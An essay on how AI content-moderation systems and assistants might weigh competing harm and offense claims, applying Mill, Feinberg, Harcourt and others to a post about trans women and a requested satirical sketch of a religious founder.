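# How AI systems should weigh offense claims when opposing groups both invoke harm

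## The problem: two groups, one piece of speech, and a system that must choose

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform will carry and how widely it will spread them. People once did most of this work, but software now does a large share of it. In June 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI did half of its content review and that the share would grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). AI assistants such as ChatGPT raise a related problem before any text exists, because the company that trains an assistant must decide in advance what it should and should not write when users ask.

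Both kinds of system face disputes in which one group reports a piece of speech as hurtful and another replies that removing it, or refusing to write it, hurts them. In these competing harm claims, each group says that meeting the other's claim would harm its own members. In everyday use, "harm" covers anything from a threat of violence to brief upset. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the word only for a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs that person. He used "offense" for an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or anger, that someone wrongfully causes in another. Much of the argument over moderation is about which of the two a complaint describes.

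### Where the standards come from

A moderation system is software that scores or labels posts so that a platform can remove, limit or keep them. The older kind learns from thousands of posts that annotators have labeled as hateful or acceptable for the company. Engineers use these examples to fit a model that predicts the label for a new post, usually as a score between 0 and 1, and the platform picks the cut-offs. It might remove everything above 0.9, send posts between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone.

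A newer kind of moderation system uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which can take the company's written policy as input along with the post. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, lists fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users among the possible gains. It lists trouble with sarcasm, humor and coded language among the known risks. Meta employees told *The Guardian* that the AI systems often miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. But to count mistakes, Meta needs a right answer to compare with, and two groups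 that both claim harm disagree about what the right answer is.

Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy bans attacks that target people for certain protected traits, but it generally leaves users free to attack ideas and organizations. The protected traits include religious affiliation, sex and gender identity, so trans people, women and religious believers can all appeal to the policy, sometimes against one another.

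Assistants get their standards differently, through training. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. Raters then compare two answers to the same request, and further training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The model can pick up habits this way that nobody wrote down. If raters tend to prefer a refusal when users request a joke about one religion, but prefer the joke when the request is about another, the assistant will probably show the same pattern.

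Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI (2025) published its own in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and acknowledged that its products did not yet fully match it. Under that version, an assistant must not produce hateful content about protected groups, and neither users nor outside developers can turn that rule off. Users can override a milder rule against gratuitous insults by asking. A short, balding professor can therefore get a roast about his height and hairline, but if a user asks for taunts aimed at a gay schoolmate, the assistant offers jokes that put nobody down.

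In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found it close to the old version in practice and complained that many of the new worked examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. Competing harm claims are difficult because they have no obvious answer.

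### Two cases

In Case 1, a user posts that trans women are men. The post names nobody.

Trans users report the post as demeaning. They say it implies to every reader that a trans woman is either deluded or lying about her own life. People who see that message daily come to expect contempt, and some leave the platform or stop being open about themselves on it. These users also say that the same sentence accompanies campaigns to exclude trans people from public places, and sometimes violence.

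Other users object to removing it. Some are women who believe that sex, not gender identity, should decide who can enter women's sports and bathrooms, and who say they cannot argue for this if they are not allowed to say who is male. Others are religious believers who hold that God made people male and female, and that a ban on saying so treats their faith as abuse. Neither side speaks for its whole group. Many women and believers agree with the trans users, and trans people disagree among themselves about how much speech a platform should remove.

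The Oversight Board considered a dispute much like this one in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), which concerned two videos. One shows a trans girl winning a track race. In the other, a woman confronts a trans woman in a university bathroom. The woman filming says she pays a lot of money to be safe there, and the trans woman answers that safety in the bathroom matters to her too. A majority of the Board let Meta leave both videos up. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, protested that the posts misgendered identifiable people (referred to them as a sex they do not identify with) and that the ruling passed this off as public debate. Before the ruling, *Meta to Decide Whether “Misgendering” Is Hate Speech*, published in Daily Citizen by the Christian organization Focus on the Family, had described the removal the complainants wanted as censorship. Case 1 is more abstract than either video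 because it is about no particular person. Rules against bullying therefore don't apply, which leaves only a claim about how a general statement affects a group.

In Case 2, a user asks an assistant for a satirical sketch about the founder of a religion.

Believers say such a sketch hurts them, whatever the writer intended, because many of them love the founder as they love a parent, or more, and model their lives on him. They say it hurts more where their community already faces contempt. They may also object to the source. A comedian is accountable for mocking the founder, while an assistant can produce the same mockery for anyone, with no effort and in unlimited amounts.

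Former believers see the refusal differently. Some grew up in communities where a person could lose their family for joking about the founder, and laughing at him helped them leave. When an assistant declines to write the sketch, they see the old taboo enforced again, this time by a company that does not share the faith. Their complaint is stronger if the same assistant will mock another religion's founder, which auditors can test by swapping the names.

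Meta's policy protects believers but allows attacks on beliefs unless they are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination. It also has an exception for satire. Many believers would object to settling Case 2 this way, because it would mean treating the founder as a belief. He was a person, and their attachment to him is part of who they are. Trans users can similarly object in Case 1 to anyone who treats the post as debate about a concept.

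### What a system can do, and who pays

Removal and refusal are the bluntest of the available responses. The others spread the cost differently.

| Response | Moderation system, Case 1 | Assistant, Case 2 | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Leave the post up and recommend it as usual | Write the sketch as asked | Trans users; believers |
| Add context | Show background or an opposing view beside the post | Write the sketch with a note on what the founder means to believers | The speaker or user, who gets an unrequested rebuttal; those who complained, who still face the words |
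| Label | Put a warning over the post | Mark the text as satire | The speaker, whose view now carries an official caution; those who complained, who may find a label too little |
| Limit reach | Stop recommending the post, or restrict sharing | No close equivalent, since the answer goes to one person | The speaker, who loses an audience and may not know it |
| Answer in part | Rarely possible with someone else's words | Write a milder sketch, perhaps about the religion's officials | The user, who gets a different joke; believers, who may dislike that one too |
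| Refuse | Remove the post | Decline to write any sketch | Women and believers who share the view; former believers |

Partial answers give assistants the most latitude. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user wants a roommate advertisement that ends "No white people". The assistant should write the advertisement and leave out the exclusion. In another, a user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps. The assistant should decline and offer instead to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. In both examples, the assistant can separate the objectionable part from something harmless. This is harder with the sketch in Case 2, because mocking the founder is what the user asked for.

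Milder measures do not resolve the disagreement either. The majority in the Board's 2025 decision mentioned dropping posts from recommendations, or limiting interactions and shares, as less intrusive ways for Meta to address intolerance. The minority thought only removal would prevent the harm it saw in the two videos.

Neither the "allow" row of the table nor the "refuse" row is neutral, though people who worry about censorship tend to treat "allow" that way and companies that worry about headlines tend to treat "refuse" that way. A platform that leaves a post up also ranks it and shows it to people who never went looking for it. McKay reports in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* that OpenAI once took the view that declining to engage with a topic can be a way of pursuing an agenda.

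Meta's January 2025 rule change shows how differently the two sides can read one result. The company deleted, among other things, its ban on statements denying that a protected group exists. Its removals of hateful content then fell by 79%, according to GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes*. A Meta official told an Australian royal commission that the purpose was to let users debate subjects such as immigration, gender and sexuality. Because the 79% figure doesn't separate wrongful removals from justified ones, people who wanted that debate will see far fewer wrongful removals, while people who relied on the old rules will see abuse that now stays up.

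The wording of a rule can favor one side. Meta's revised policy used the term "transgenderism", which the Oversight Board said suggests that being trans is an ideology rather than an identity. The Board asked for neutral wording. According to GLAAD, Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in March 2026, nearly a year later.

### Sincerity, harm and restriction

People on both sides tend to treat three questions as one: whether a claim is sincere, whether it describes a harm, and whether it justifies restricting the speech. A trans user who writes "this hurts, so take it down" goes straight from sincerity to restriction. An opponent does the same by arguing that the post should stay up simply because the complainers are only trying to win an argument.

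Meta has a rough test for whether a person who complains is sincere. When a post makes claims about a private adult's gender identity, the company acts only if that adult reports it, reasoning that a report from the target shows they really feel attacked. Nine people reported the bathroom video, but the woman in it did not, so Meta left it up. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would have found a violation if she had reported the video herself. The Board accepted the purpose of the test but worried about the burden on people who are already being harassed. The test doesn't help in Case 1 because the post has no individual target. Sincerity also matters less than either side supposes, since people can be truly hurt by something that doesn't harm their interests, and someone who complains for tactical reasons may still be right that the speech does damage.

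Whether a claim describes a harm depends on what the speech does to people's lives, and the Board's members disagreed about that, not about whether anyone's distress was real. The majority granted that the two posts might be deeply offensive and even hurtful, but did not think they made violence or discrimination likely or imminent. The minority considered the posts against a background of worsening violence and found that they contributed to an imminent risk of both.

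Even a real harm may not justify restriction, because it may be too small or too loosely tied to the speech, or a gentler measure may deal with it. The verdict can also be that a platform must remove the speech, may remove it, or must not remove it, and public argument over moderation often confuses the three. The minority thought Meta had a duty to remove the videos. Some members of the majority thought Meta was free to adopt a stricter rule against misgendering, as long as the rule was clear and the company enforced it consistently, but was not obliged to.

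All three questions also apply to the reply. A former believer who says that a refusal repeats an old silencing is very likely sincere. It is less obvious whether the refusal harms them, since it could be a minor inconvenience or part of a pattern that keeps people like them from speaking. If it does harm them, the harm must still be serious enough to require the company to produce the sketch, which is a larger demand than asking it to leave someone else's post alone.

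### A company is not a state

Most of the ideas people bring to these disputes were developed with governments in mind. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows a state to restrict expression only under a clear rule, for a legitimate aim, and no further than necessary. The Oversight Board applies this test to Meta but quotes a UN expert's caution that "companies do not have the obligations of Governments". A state can fine or imprison a speaker, who usually cannot opt out of its laws, whereas Meta can delete the post or close the account, and the speaker can say the same thing elsewhere.

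An assistant's refusal takes away even less. The former believer in Case 2 can still write the sketch alone or try another assistant, and can publish the result anywhere that will accept it. "Silencing" fits a blasphemy prosecution best, a deleted post less well, and a refusal least. The company is also being asked to compose the words, so in refusing it is more like an illustrator turning down a commission than a censor.

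Two facts support the opposite view. OpenAI says its systems interact with hundreds of millions of people, so one line in its rules can block a kind of joke for all of them at once, without a vote or a court ruling. The company also has its own interests in the outcome. The goals OpenAI gave for its rules in 2025 include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, which would not count as a legitimate aim for a government under Article 19. An illustrator may also turn down work for fear of bad publicity, but the customer can then ask thousands of others, whereas only a handful of companies make the most widely used assistants.

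## Harm: why the harm principle does not settle the dispute

People on both sides of arguments over restricting speech usually start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher held that society may use its power against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others", not for the adult's own good or because other people disapprove. Mill meant the principle to limit social pressure as well as law, so it extends fairly easily to a platform that deletes posts. It applies less well to an assistant that declines to write something, because the user remains free to write it.

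Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) defines the narrower sense of harm as a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs them. Interests, as he used the term, are a person's stakes in lasting aims, such as raising a family or writing a novel, and in what those aims depend on, such as health, money and emotional stability.

Suppose someone posts a false claim that a nurse steals drugs from patients, and the hospital fires her. The lie clearly harms her, because she loses her income and perhaps her career, and the person who lied had no right to do that to her. Now suppose a passenger on a bus overhears a tasteless joke, winces, and forgets it by evening. The joke has not harmed her, because it has not made anything she was trying to do in life harder. The definition also excludes some real losses. An honest review that drives customers away from a bad restaurant sets back the owner's interests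 without wronging him.

The words alone do not show whether a case involves harm or only offense. In *Harm Principles*, the legal philosopher James Edwards grants that a joke in bad taste need not harm anyone, but adds that offensive jokes can shut a person out of the life of a workplace, which is a harm. The trans users in Case 1 describe effects of this kind when they say that people leave the platform or hide who they are. Their opponents also describe a setback, saying they can no longer argue for a policy they care about. Both sides have framed their complaints as Feinberg's definition of harm requires.

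### Harcourt's argument

In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt found the same pattern across American law and politics and concluded that the principle was "collapsing under the weight of its own success".

1. The harm principle sets a threshold. If conduct harms nobody else, the state may not restrict it. If it does harm others, the state may consider a restriction, but constitutional rights, practicality and much else still bear on whether to impose one.
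2. The principle won the argument among legal philosophers, so people who wanted to restrict something began to present their moral objections as claims about harm. Their opponents did the same.
3. Someone can now make a more than trivial case for harm in almost every such dispute, so the threshold rarely excludes anything.
4. The principle contains no measure for comparing one serious harm with another.
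5. It therefore no longer decides these disputes.

The victory in the second step came out of a British debate. In 1957 a government committee recommended that private homosexual acts between consenting adults should no longer be a crime. The judge Patrick Devlin objected that a society may use its laws to protect its shared morality, because it could fall apart without one. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied with Mill's principle and pointed out that Devlin had no evidence that a society could fall apart this way. Hart thought the claim deserved no more respect than the emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Most philosophers who followed the exchange thought Hart had won.

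Later campaigners for restrictions talked about harm. When fourteen Chicago neighborhoods voted in November 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores, the mayor spoke of home values, children and quality of life, and denied that he was bringing back prohibition. Opponents of restrictions changed their language too. Those who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime now stressed the harm the war on drugs was doing.

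Of Harcourt's examples, pornography is the closest to a dispute over online speech, and it shows that people can agree that speech causes harm and still disagree about what to do. The traditional complaint was that pornography is immoral. The feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued instead that it injures women, because it changes how men think and behave, and she wrote in detail about violence and rape. Indianapolis passed an ordinance based on her proposal, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1985. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, accepted the harm but thought it only proved how powerful pornography was as speech, and that the Constitution therefore protected it. The philosopher Judith Butler also accepted that pornography could harm women but disagreed with MacKinnon about how, arguing that there is a gap between the speech and the injury that women can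 use to resist.

Harcourt returned to his argument in 2013. That year, in *United States v. Windsor*, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that recognized only marriages between a man and a woman. The law's defenders had appealed to the interests of children, while the majority wrote that the law humiliated children being raised by same-sex couples. Both sides invoked harm to children, and the Court based its decision on constitutional guarantees of liberty and equality.

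Feinberg anticipated the problem of comparison. He wrote fifteen supplementary rules for applying the harm principle, including some on minor, unlikely or widely spread harms. But he conceded that when serious interests conflict, a legislator has to compare them with "his own fallible judgment". This leaves what Harcourt calls "a cacophony of competing harm arguments without any way to resolve them". Harcourt still thought that attention to harms on all sides might lead to better-informed decisions and better-fitting remedies.

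The argument's third step is its weakest. Widespread allegations of harm don't show that harm is widespread, and a decision-maker can still ask for evidence, as Hart did with Devlin. Harcourt was mainly studying how lawyers, activists and politicians argue. A careful judge might still use the harm principle to exclude a good deal, even if it no longer excludes anything in public debate. In Case 1, a platform could ask how many trans users, if any, posts like this one drive away. If the number is substantial, though, the platform is back at Harcourt's fourth step, because it still has to compare that loss with the other side's.

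Harcourt also says little about who bears the burden of proof under the principle. Under Mill's rule, whoever wants a restriction must show harm. The trans users in Case 1 therefore have to meet the threshold before the platform may remove anything, while the women and believers who share the view don't have to show that removal would harm them. Their loss matters only later, when the platform weighs it against the harm to the trans users. In Case 2 the burden is harder to place. If a refusal does not count as using power over the user, the company can decline without believers having to show harm. The former believers would have to argue that the company owes them the sketch, and Mill's principle gives no grounds for that claim.

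### Narrowing the concept of harm

A stricter definition of harm might exclude most of these complaints, but Nils Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that none of the main candidates gives a plausible version of the principle. He calls the difficulty the scope problem. A good definition has to leave out mere offense, or a state could ban homosexuality because it upsets people, but it also has to include everything that a state plainly should prevent.

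If harm is any loss of well-being, then offense counts, because it is unpleasant. Requiring a minimum loss does not exclude offense either. If intense pain in one person is enough to justify a restriction, then slightly milder pain in a hundred people must be enough too, and so must still milder pain in two hundred. Holtug repeats this step until he reaches a tiny upset spread over a very large number of people. His example is Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, which many Muslims took as an insult to their faith. If enough readers suffer a little, this version of the principle no longer rules out banning the book. Believers could make the same argument about a widely shared sketch in Case 2.

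Feinberg's focus on lasting interests seems to provide a better filter, since a brief upset does not set them back. Holtug raises two objections. First, someone who fires stones from a slingshot at passers-by for fun causes only brief pain and ruins nobody's plans, yet the police should obviously stop her. Second, offense sometimes does set back a person's deepest aims. A believer may want above all for the faith to flourish, and ridicule can hinder that. Holtug cites the political theorist Brian Barry, who thought that few people gain or lose a religion through critical reasoning and that making fanatics ashamed of their fanaticism works better.

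This creates a problem in Case 2. The former believers say that laughing at the founder helped them leave. The more a sketch helps them leave, the stronger the believers' claim that it sets back what they care about most. That claim would fail if a person's interests covered only their own life, not what other people believe. But Holtug points out that spreading lies that end a candidate's career would then not harm her if she wanted office only to protect the environment.

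The slingshot example is the less persuasive of the two, because Feinberg allowed grounds for restriction besides harm, including serious offense. Holtug also acknowledges that Feinberg would probably not count the novel as harmful, since Rushdie may have wronged nobody by publishing it. Holtug himself thinks the book probably does some harm, but he doesn't favor a ban because he thinks other concerns outweigh that harm. He objects that anyone who defends the book this way is weighing interests, and could do so without the harm principle.

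In a more recent paper, *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi propose a stricter account of harm than Feinberg's. They tie harm to needs that a person cannot give up, such as nutrition. Roughly, someone suffers harm when bodily damage or the conditions around them impair their capacity to meet such needs. For citizens, the account also covers the capacities to judge what is just and to form a view of the good life. It excludes anger, shock and offense as such, as well as the contempt a speaker expresses for a group of people or a religion. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi accept that people can use the harm principle without a flawless theory of harm, but they want a systematic way to tell harm from other bad effects.

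Their definition excludes most of the harms claimed in Case 2, including the believers' hurt and the former believers' annoyance at a refusal, which leaves their capacities unchanged. In Case 1 it excludes the complaint that the post is demeaning, but not the complaint that living with constant contempt damages people's health or their ability to take part in public life. The other side can still argue that a ban makes it harder for them to reason with fellow citizens about what is just. So even the narrowest of these definitions removes only the weaker arguments on each side.

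### Building rights into harm

Another repair uses the moral half of Feinberg's definition, which requires that a harm wrong someone. According to Harcourt, Mill moved in this direction himself, and by the final restatement in *On Liberty* he was writing about interests that "ought to be considered as rights". If harm means violating a right, Holtug's examples are easy to decide. The woman with the slingshot violates the rights of the people she hits, and Rushdie arguably violates nobody's.

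The objection is that this is circular. To find out whether the post in Case 1 does harm, a moderator would first need to know whether trans people have a right not to face such statements, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about. Holtug gives the example of a state that taxes the rich to pay for health care for the poor. On one libertarian view, the poor have no right to treatment at other people's expense, so the tax prevents no harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz counted people as harmed when they end up worse off than they are entitled to be, so he could say that the tax does prevent harm. Neither the libertarian nor Raz can apply the harm principle without a theory of justice, and that theory would be enough to decide whether the tax is justified.

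*What is the Harm Principle For?* similarly concludes that one account of criminal law, in which wrongfulness already plays a strong part, would lose little without its principles about harm and offense. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, views the harm principle more favorably, as shorthand for a systematic moral theory. That shorthand is useful among people who share the theory, but the two sides in Case 1 do not share it.

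A strict libertarian could dismiss every claim in both cases, on the grounds that nobody has a right to other people's good opinion, to space on Meta's servers or to a sketch from somebody else's software, and that the companies may therefore do as they please. On Raz's view, a person's range of options matters, so several of the claims stand. A trans woman who avoids public life has fewer options, and so, to some degree, does a campaigner whom the largest platforms refuse to host. The former believer has lost very little, since there are other ways to get a sketch. A rights-based definition of harm can remove claims, but which ones it removes depends on the underlying theory, and each side will choose the theory that protects it.

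### Several harm principles

Edwards thinks there are several harm principles, and that the debate has gone wrong by assuming there is only one. Many of the standard objections apply to only some of them. Mill makes preventing harm a condition that every restriction has to meet, while Feinberg treats it as one good reason among others. The versions also differ in whether the test of harm concerns the conduct, the effects of the rule against it, or the purposes of the people who make the rule.

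English law on battery forbids almost any unwanted touching beyond what people ordinarily expect, though many such touches hurt nobody. The law fails the harm principle if every forbidden act must be harmful, but it may pass if the rule only has to prevent harm, because people who felt free to touch strangers "harmlessly" would sometimes misjudge or start a fight. A platform could similarly argue that a rule against a mild kind of post keeps out worse ones.

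| Where the harm must lie | Case 1: removing the post | Case 2: refusing the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| In the speech | Hard to show for a single post; easier if many such posts do damage together, as with pollution | Hard to show for a sketch that one user reads in private |
| In what the rule would prevent | Depends on whether trans users stay and fare better once the platform removes such posts | Depends on whether users simply get the same sketch elsewhere |
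| In what the rule-maker means to prevent | Met if the company wants to protect trans users; not met if it wants to reassure advertisers | Met if the company wants to protect believers; not met if it wants to avoid bad publicity |

Edwards defends the version in the middle row. On its own it would be very weak, since even a ban on picking daisies would prevent a few back injuries. He therefore adds the conditions that no other way of preventing the harm is morally better overall and that the rule does not cause harm out of proportion to the harm it prevents.

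One argument for this version also applies well to moderation. Lawmakers cannot control whom criminal law will hurt, and it will almost certainly hurt some people who don't deserve it, so they should use it only where it prevents harm. Edwards notes that the argument need not apply only to law. Moderation software also makes mistakes that its owners cannot fully control. But a wrongly deleted post is a much smaller injury than a wrongful prison sentence, so the benefit needed to justify the software is presumably smaller too.

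In Case 1, this version treats the two claims differently. The trans users' claim supports removal only if a removal rule would prevent some harm and a label or limited reach would not be the better choice. The women's and believers' claim counts against the rule. If a ban sent the same posts to another site where trans users still saw them, or if trans users left the platform anyway, the platform would have no case for removal, however sincere the complaint. In Case 2, a refusal that delays a user by a minute prevents almost no harm. A company could still refuse on other grounds, such as not wanting to write the material, but it could not honestly call the refusal harm prevention.

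This is a better answer to Harcourt than a new definition of harm, because it rules out some restrictions even after both sides have made a plausible case. It does not settle cases where removal would prevent substantial harm to trans users but also do substantial harm to the people it silences. Someone then has to judge proportion, a subject Edwards says he can only begin to address. He does mention that harm officials cause may weigh more than harm they merely allow. That would favor leaving the post up, except that a platform that recommends a post to strangers does more than allow it.

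### Threats, incitement and harassment

These difficulties concern borderline cases. Every definition above counts a serious threat as harm. If a trans woman gets a message that someone will be waiting outside her office, she may stop going to work. The message sets back her interests, violates her rights, reduces her options and can make it harder to earn what she needs to live on. A woman who gets the same message for saying that sex cannot change suffers the same harm, and a moderator can recognize both harms without deciding who is right about gender.

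The harm principle covers incitement, even though incitement works through other people's choices. In Holtug's example, a racist leader who urges followers to kill Black people does harm, although the followers decide for themselves whether to act. Mill thought people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish someone who delivers it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same, but the crowd may act on it within minutes. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that Mill accepted a risk of harm as grounds for interference, so no one has to wait for the attack.

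Targeted harassment is repeated and aimed at a particular person. One rude message may only annoy her, but fifty, some of them copied to her employer, can push her off the platform or out of her job.

Distress at a view is different, because the person is upset that somebody holds the view or has expressed it. The distress can be severe and may be a sign of something worse, but by itself it does not affect the person's plans or opportunities. Small changes would take either case beyond distress at a view. The post in Case 1 would become harassment if its author added a colleague's photograph and reposted it every morning, and incitement if he told an angry crowd where to find her that night. The sketch in Case 2 would become harassment if the user sent a convert forty versions of it. As they stand, the post has no target and neither text calls for anyone to act. The trans users' claim of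 harm has to rest on the combined effect of many such posts, and the believers' claim rests mostly on the distress itself.

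## Offense: Feinberg's balancing test applied to both sides

Distress at a view does not count as harm on most of these definitions, so a strict reading of Mill would not treat it as grounds for restriction. But Wright (2024), in *Harm and Offense Today*, points out that Mill let the law forbid public "offences against decency" even when the conduct directly injures only the people who take part in it. Feinberg went further and gave offense its own principle in *Offense to Others* (1985), the sequel to *Harm to Others*. Both sides in Case 2 could appeal to such a principle, because people on either side may take serious offense at the other's preferred outcome even though neither side can easily show that it harms them.

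### The bus ride

The states of mind involved in offense, in Feinberg's sense, have little in common except that nobody likes them. His list, which appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), includes embarrassment, irritation and even boredom. Cohen-Almagor (2020) points out in *Taking Profound Offence Seriously* that offense in this sense also involves resenting the person who caused it.

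Feinberg asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment, to show why such states might matter to the law. The political scientist Brubaker, who reviewed the book in 1986, counted thirty-one stories about the other passengers, in six groups. One passenger scrapes his fingernails across a slate. Some eat vomit, and others have sex in the seats. A party of mourners jokes while smashing the face of a corpse. Feinberg expects most readers to want the law to stop at least some of this.

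The offensive conduct on Feinberg's bus doesn't harm the rider in his sense, because she reaches her appointment with her health, money and prospects intact. But she can hardly think about anything else during the ride, and she can't get off without missing the appointment. Feinberg compared her to someone with a noisy neighbor. Nuisance law already limits noise and stench because they take over people's attention in places they can't reasonably leave, and he thought offensive conduct could take over attention in the same way. People have to notice conduct to be offended by it, whereas a pickpocket can harm a passenger who sleeps through the whole ride.

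The offense principle holds that preventing serious offense to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, if the prohibition would probably work and no equally effective measure would be less burdensome. Stronger reasons against the prohibition can still outweigh this one. The penalties should also be light, and course notes from Pomona College compare them to a parking ticket.

### What goes on each side of the scale

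Everyone finds something offensive, so an offense principle could justify banning almost anything. Feinberg answered with a balancing test adapted from nuisance law. A legislator weighs how serious the offense is against how reasonable the conduct is, with a presumption in favor of liberty.

Feinberg treated offense as more serious the more intense it is, the longer it lasts and the more people would feel it. It is less serious if people can easily avoid it. A pornographic film in an adult cinema offends few of the people who would hate it, because they would have to go out of their way to see it. People who knowingly sought out the offensive material have little reason to complain. Feinberg also gave less weight to offense that comes from unusual sensitivity, so someone who feels sick at the sight of brightly colored clothes has a weak claim that others should stop wearing them.

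On the other side of the scale, conduct is more reasonable if it matters a great deal to the person doing it or has value for society. It is less reasonable if the person could easily do it at a time or place where it would bother fewer people, if it doesn't suit the neighborhood, or if the motive is spite. Speech gets special protection. According to *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018), Feinberg held that "no degree of offensiveness in the expressed opinion itself" could outweigh the case for free expression. The manner of expression sometimes could, as when someone shouts an opinion through a loudspeaker at three in the morning.

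Feinberg's test deliberately omits whether people are right to take offense, because he did not want officials ruling on which feelings are reasonable. If nearly everyone feels intense offense at conduct with hardly any value, he wrote, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not". This makes the test appealing in religious disputes, since a moderator can apply it without deciding whether a religion's founder deserves reverence.

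In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch (2002) argue that this omission is a mistake. They would count conduct as offensive only if it treats people without due respect or consideration. Someone who can't stand a stranger's luminous orange tie has no complaint against him unless there is a further reason he should not wear it, such as an intention to insult the other guests at a St. Patrick's Day ball. Without this requirement, they say, a state could ban begging once enough passers-by found it sufficiently irritating.

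Under their version, both sides in Case 2 must name a wrong. The believers can call the sketch an insult, but they still have to explain how a text that one person reads alone insults them. A polite refusal does not insult the former believers, but one that scolds them for asking might, and so might a policy of refusing jokes about their old religion while writing jokes about others.

### Case 2, worked twice

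Suppose a former believer asks for the sketch in a private chat and shows it to nobody. If the assistant writes it, believers may be offended, and the conduct to assess is the writing. If the assistant declines, former believers may be offended, and the conduct to assess is the refusal. The first six rows of the table concern the seriousness of the offense, and the last five concern the reasonableness of the conduct.

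| Factor | The assistant writes the sketch; believers take offense | The assistant refuses; former believers take offense | Effect on the two claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Often severe, if believers learn of it | Usually irritation; more for someone who lost a family over such a joke | Favors believers |
| Duration | May fade or last for years | May fade or revive memories that last for years | Cancels |
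| Extent | Perhaps millions would mind, but none of them sees the sketch | Fewer would mind, but everyone who asks meets the refusal | Unclear: depends on whether one counts people who would mind or people it reaches |
| Avoidability | Complete, since they never come across the sketch | Partial, since users can switch assistants but only after a refusal | Favors former believers |
| Sought out | No, unless a believer requests the sketch in order to complain | No, unless a user wants a refusal to post as evidence | Cancels |
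| Unusual susceptibility | A common reaction among believers | A common reaction among people who left a strict community | Cancels |
| Importance to whoever acts | Can be part of how the user leaves the faith | Spares the company bad publicity, or writing something it dislikes | Favors former believers |
| Social value | Criticism of religion, though for an audience of one | Small, if users get the sketch elsewhere | Favors former believers |
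| Alternatives | The user can write it alone or ask another assistant | The company can offer a milder sketch or add a note | Cancels |
| Place | A private chat | The same private chat | Cancels |
| Malice | Usually none | None | Cancels |

More than half of the factors weigh equally for both sides, though some only roughly. Avoidability separates the claims most, because it weakens the believers' advantage on intensity. Offense has to be felt, so believers who never hear of a sketch are not offended, while the former believers do feel offense, though it may be mild.

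The table's entry on whether a reaction is unusual is less certain than it looks, because the answer depends on the comparison group. The average member of the public might find both groups oversensitive. *Offensive Conduct*, a 1990 dissertation, criticizes the legal idea of a "standard person" for this reason and would give weight to vulnerabilities that a whole group shares. The table does this for both groups. A moderator who compared believers with other believers, but former believers with the general public, would bias the test without noticing.

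Feinberg designed the test to decide what the law may forbid, so the former believers aren't entitled to the sketch even though the balance favors them. Forbidding the refusal would mean forcing a company to write something because its customers were annoyed. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that offense gives the company hardly any reason to refuse in private, so a refusal would need another justification.

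Posting the sketch changes the result. Believers may now see it, perhaps because a platform recommended it to them, so the extent of the offense grows and it becomes harder to avoid. Place and malice also begin to matter. The user's own satire account reaches mostly people who like satire, but a sketch posted under a congregation's funeral notice reaches people who came there to grieve, and it is hard to think of a motive for posting it there other than spite.

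The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes the prosecution of Harry Taylor, who left anti-religious cartoons in the prayer room of Liverpool's John Lennon Airport in 2010. Nobody could have complained if Taylor had kept them at home, but in a prayer room the people most likely to find them were the people they mocked. Feinberg's test gives some support for keeping such cartoons out of the room, but not for a penalty as serious as the six-month suspended sentence Taylor received.

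Even in public, the special protection for opinions limits what the believers can ask for. A platform could remove the sketch from the funeral notice because of where it appears, but deleting it everywhere would treat mockery of the founder as unacceptable in itself. Simpson notes that Feinberg was more confident than the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that the law can separate an offensive manner from a message. That separation is difficult with satire. The user might be able to replace a crude sexual joke, but if the user's point is that the founder was a fraud, a respectful version would lose that point.

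Case 1 is simpler. The bare statement that trans women are men expresses an opinion, and its manner adds no further offense. Feinberg's principle can't justify deleting it for offensiveness, however many people it upsets, although it might justify action against someone who adds slurs or posts it repeatedly in a trans support group. Trans users who want the post removed must rely on their claim of harm or on an argument about equal standing. Their opponents' anger at a removal is subject to the same limit as the former believers' anger at a refusal.

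### Profound offense and bare knowledge

In reply to the table, the believers may say that they object to the sketch's existence, so keeping it out of their sight misses the point. Feinberg called this reaction profound offense. Brubaker explains that, unlike the annoyance of the bus ride, it strikes at something much deeper than a person's taste, and knowing about the act is enough to cause it. It is also impersonal. The bus rider objects to the fingernails because they set her teeth on edge, whereas someone appalled by the desecration of an icon objects because they think desecration is wrong.

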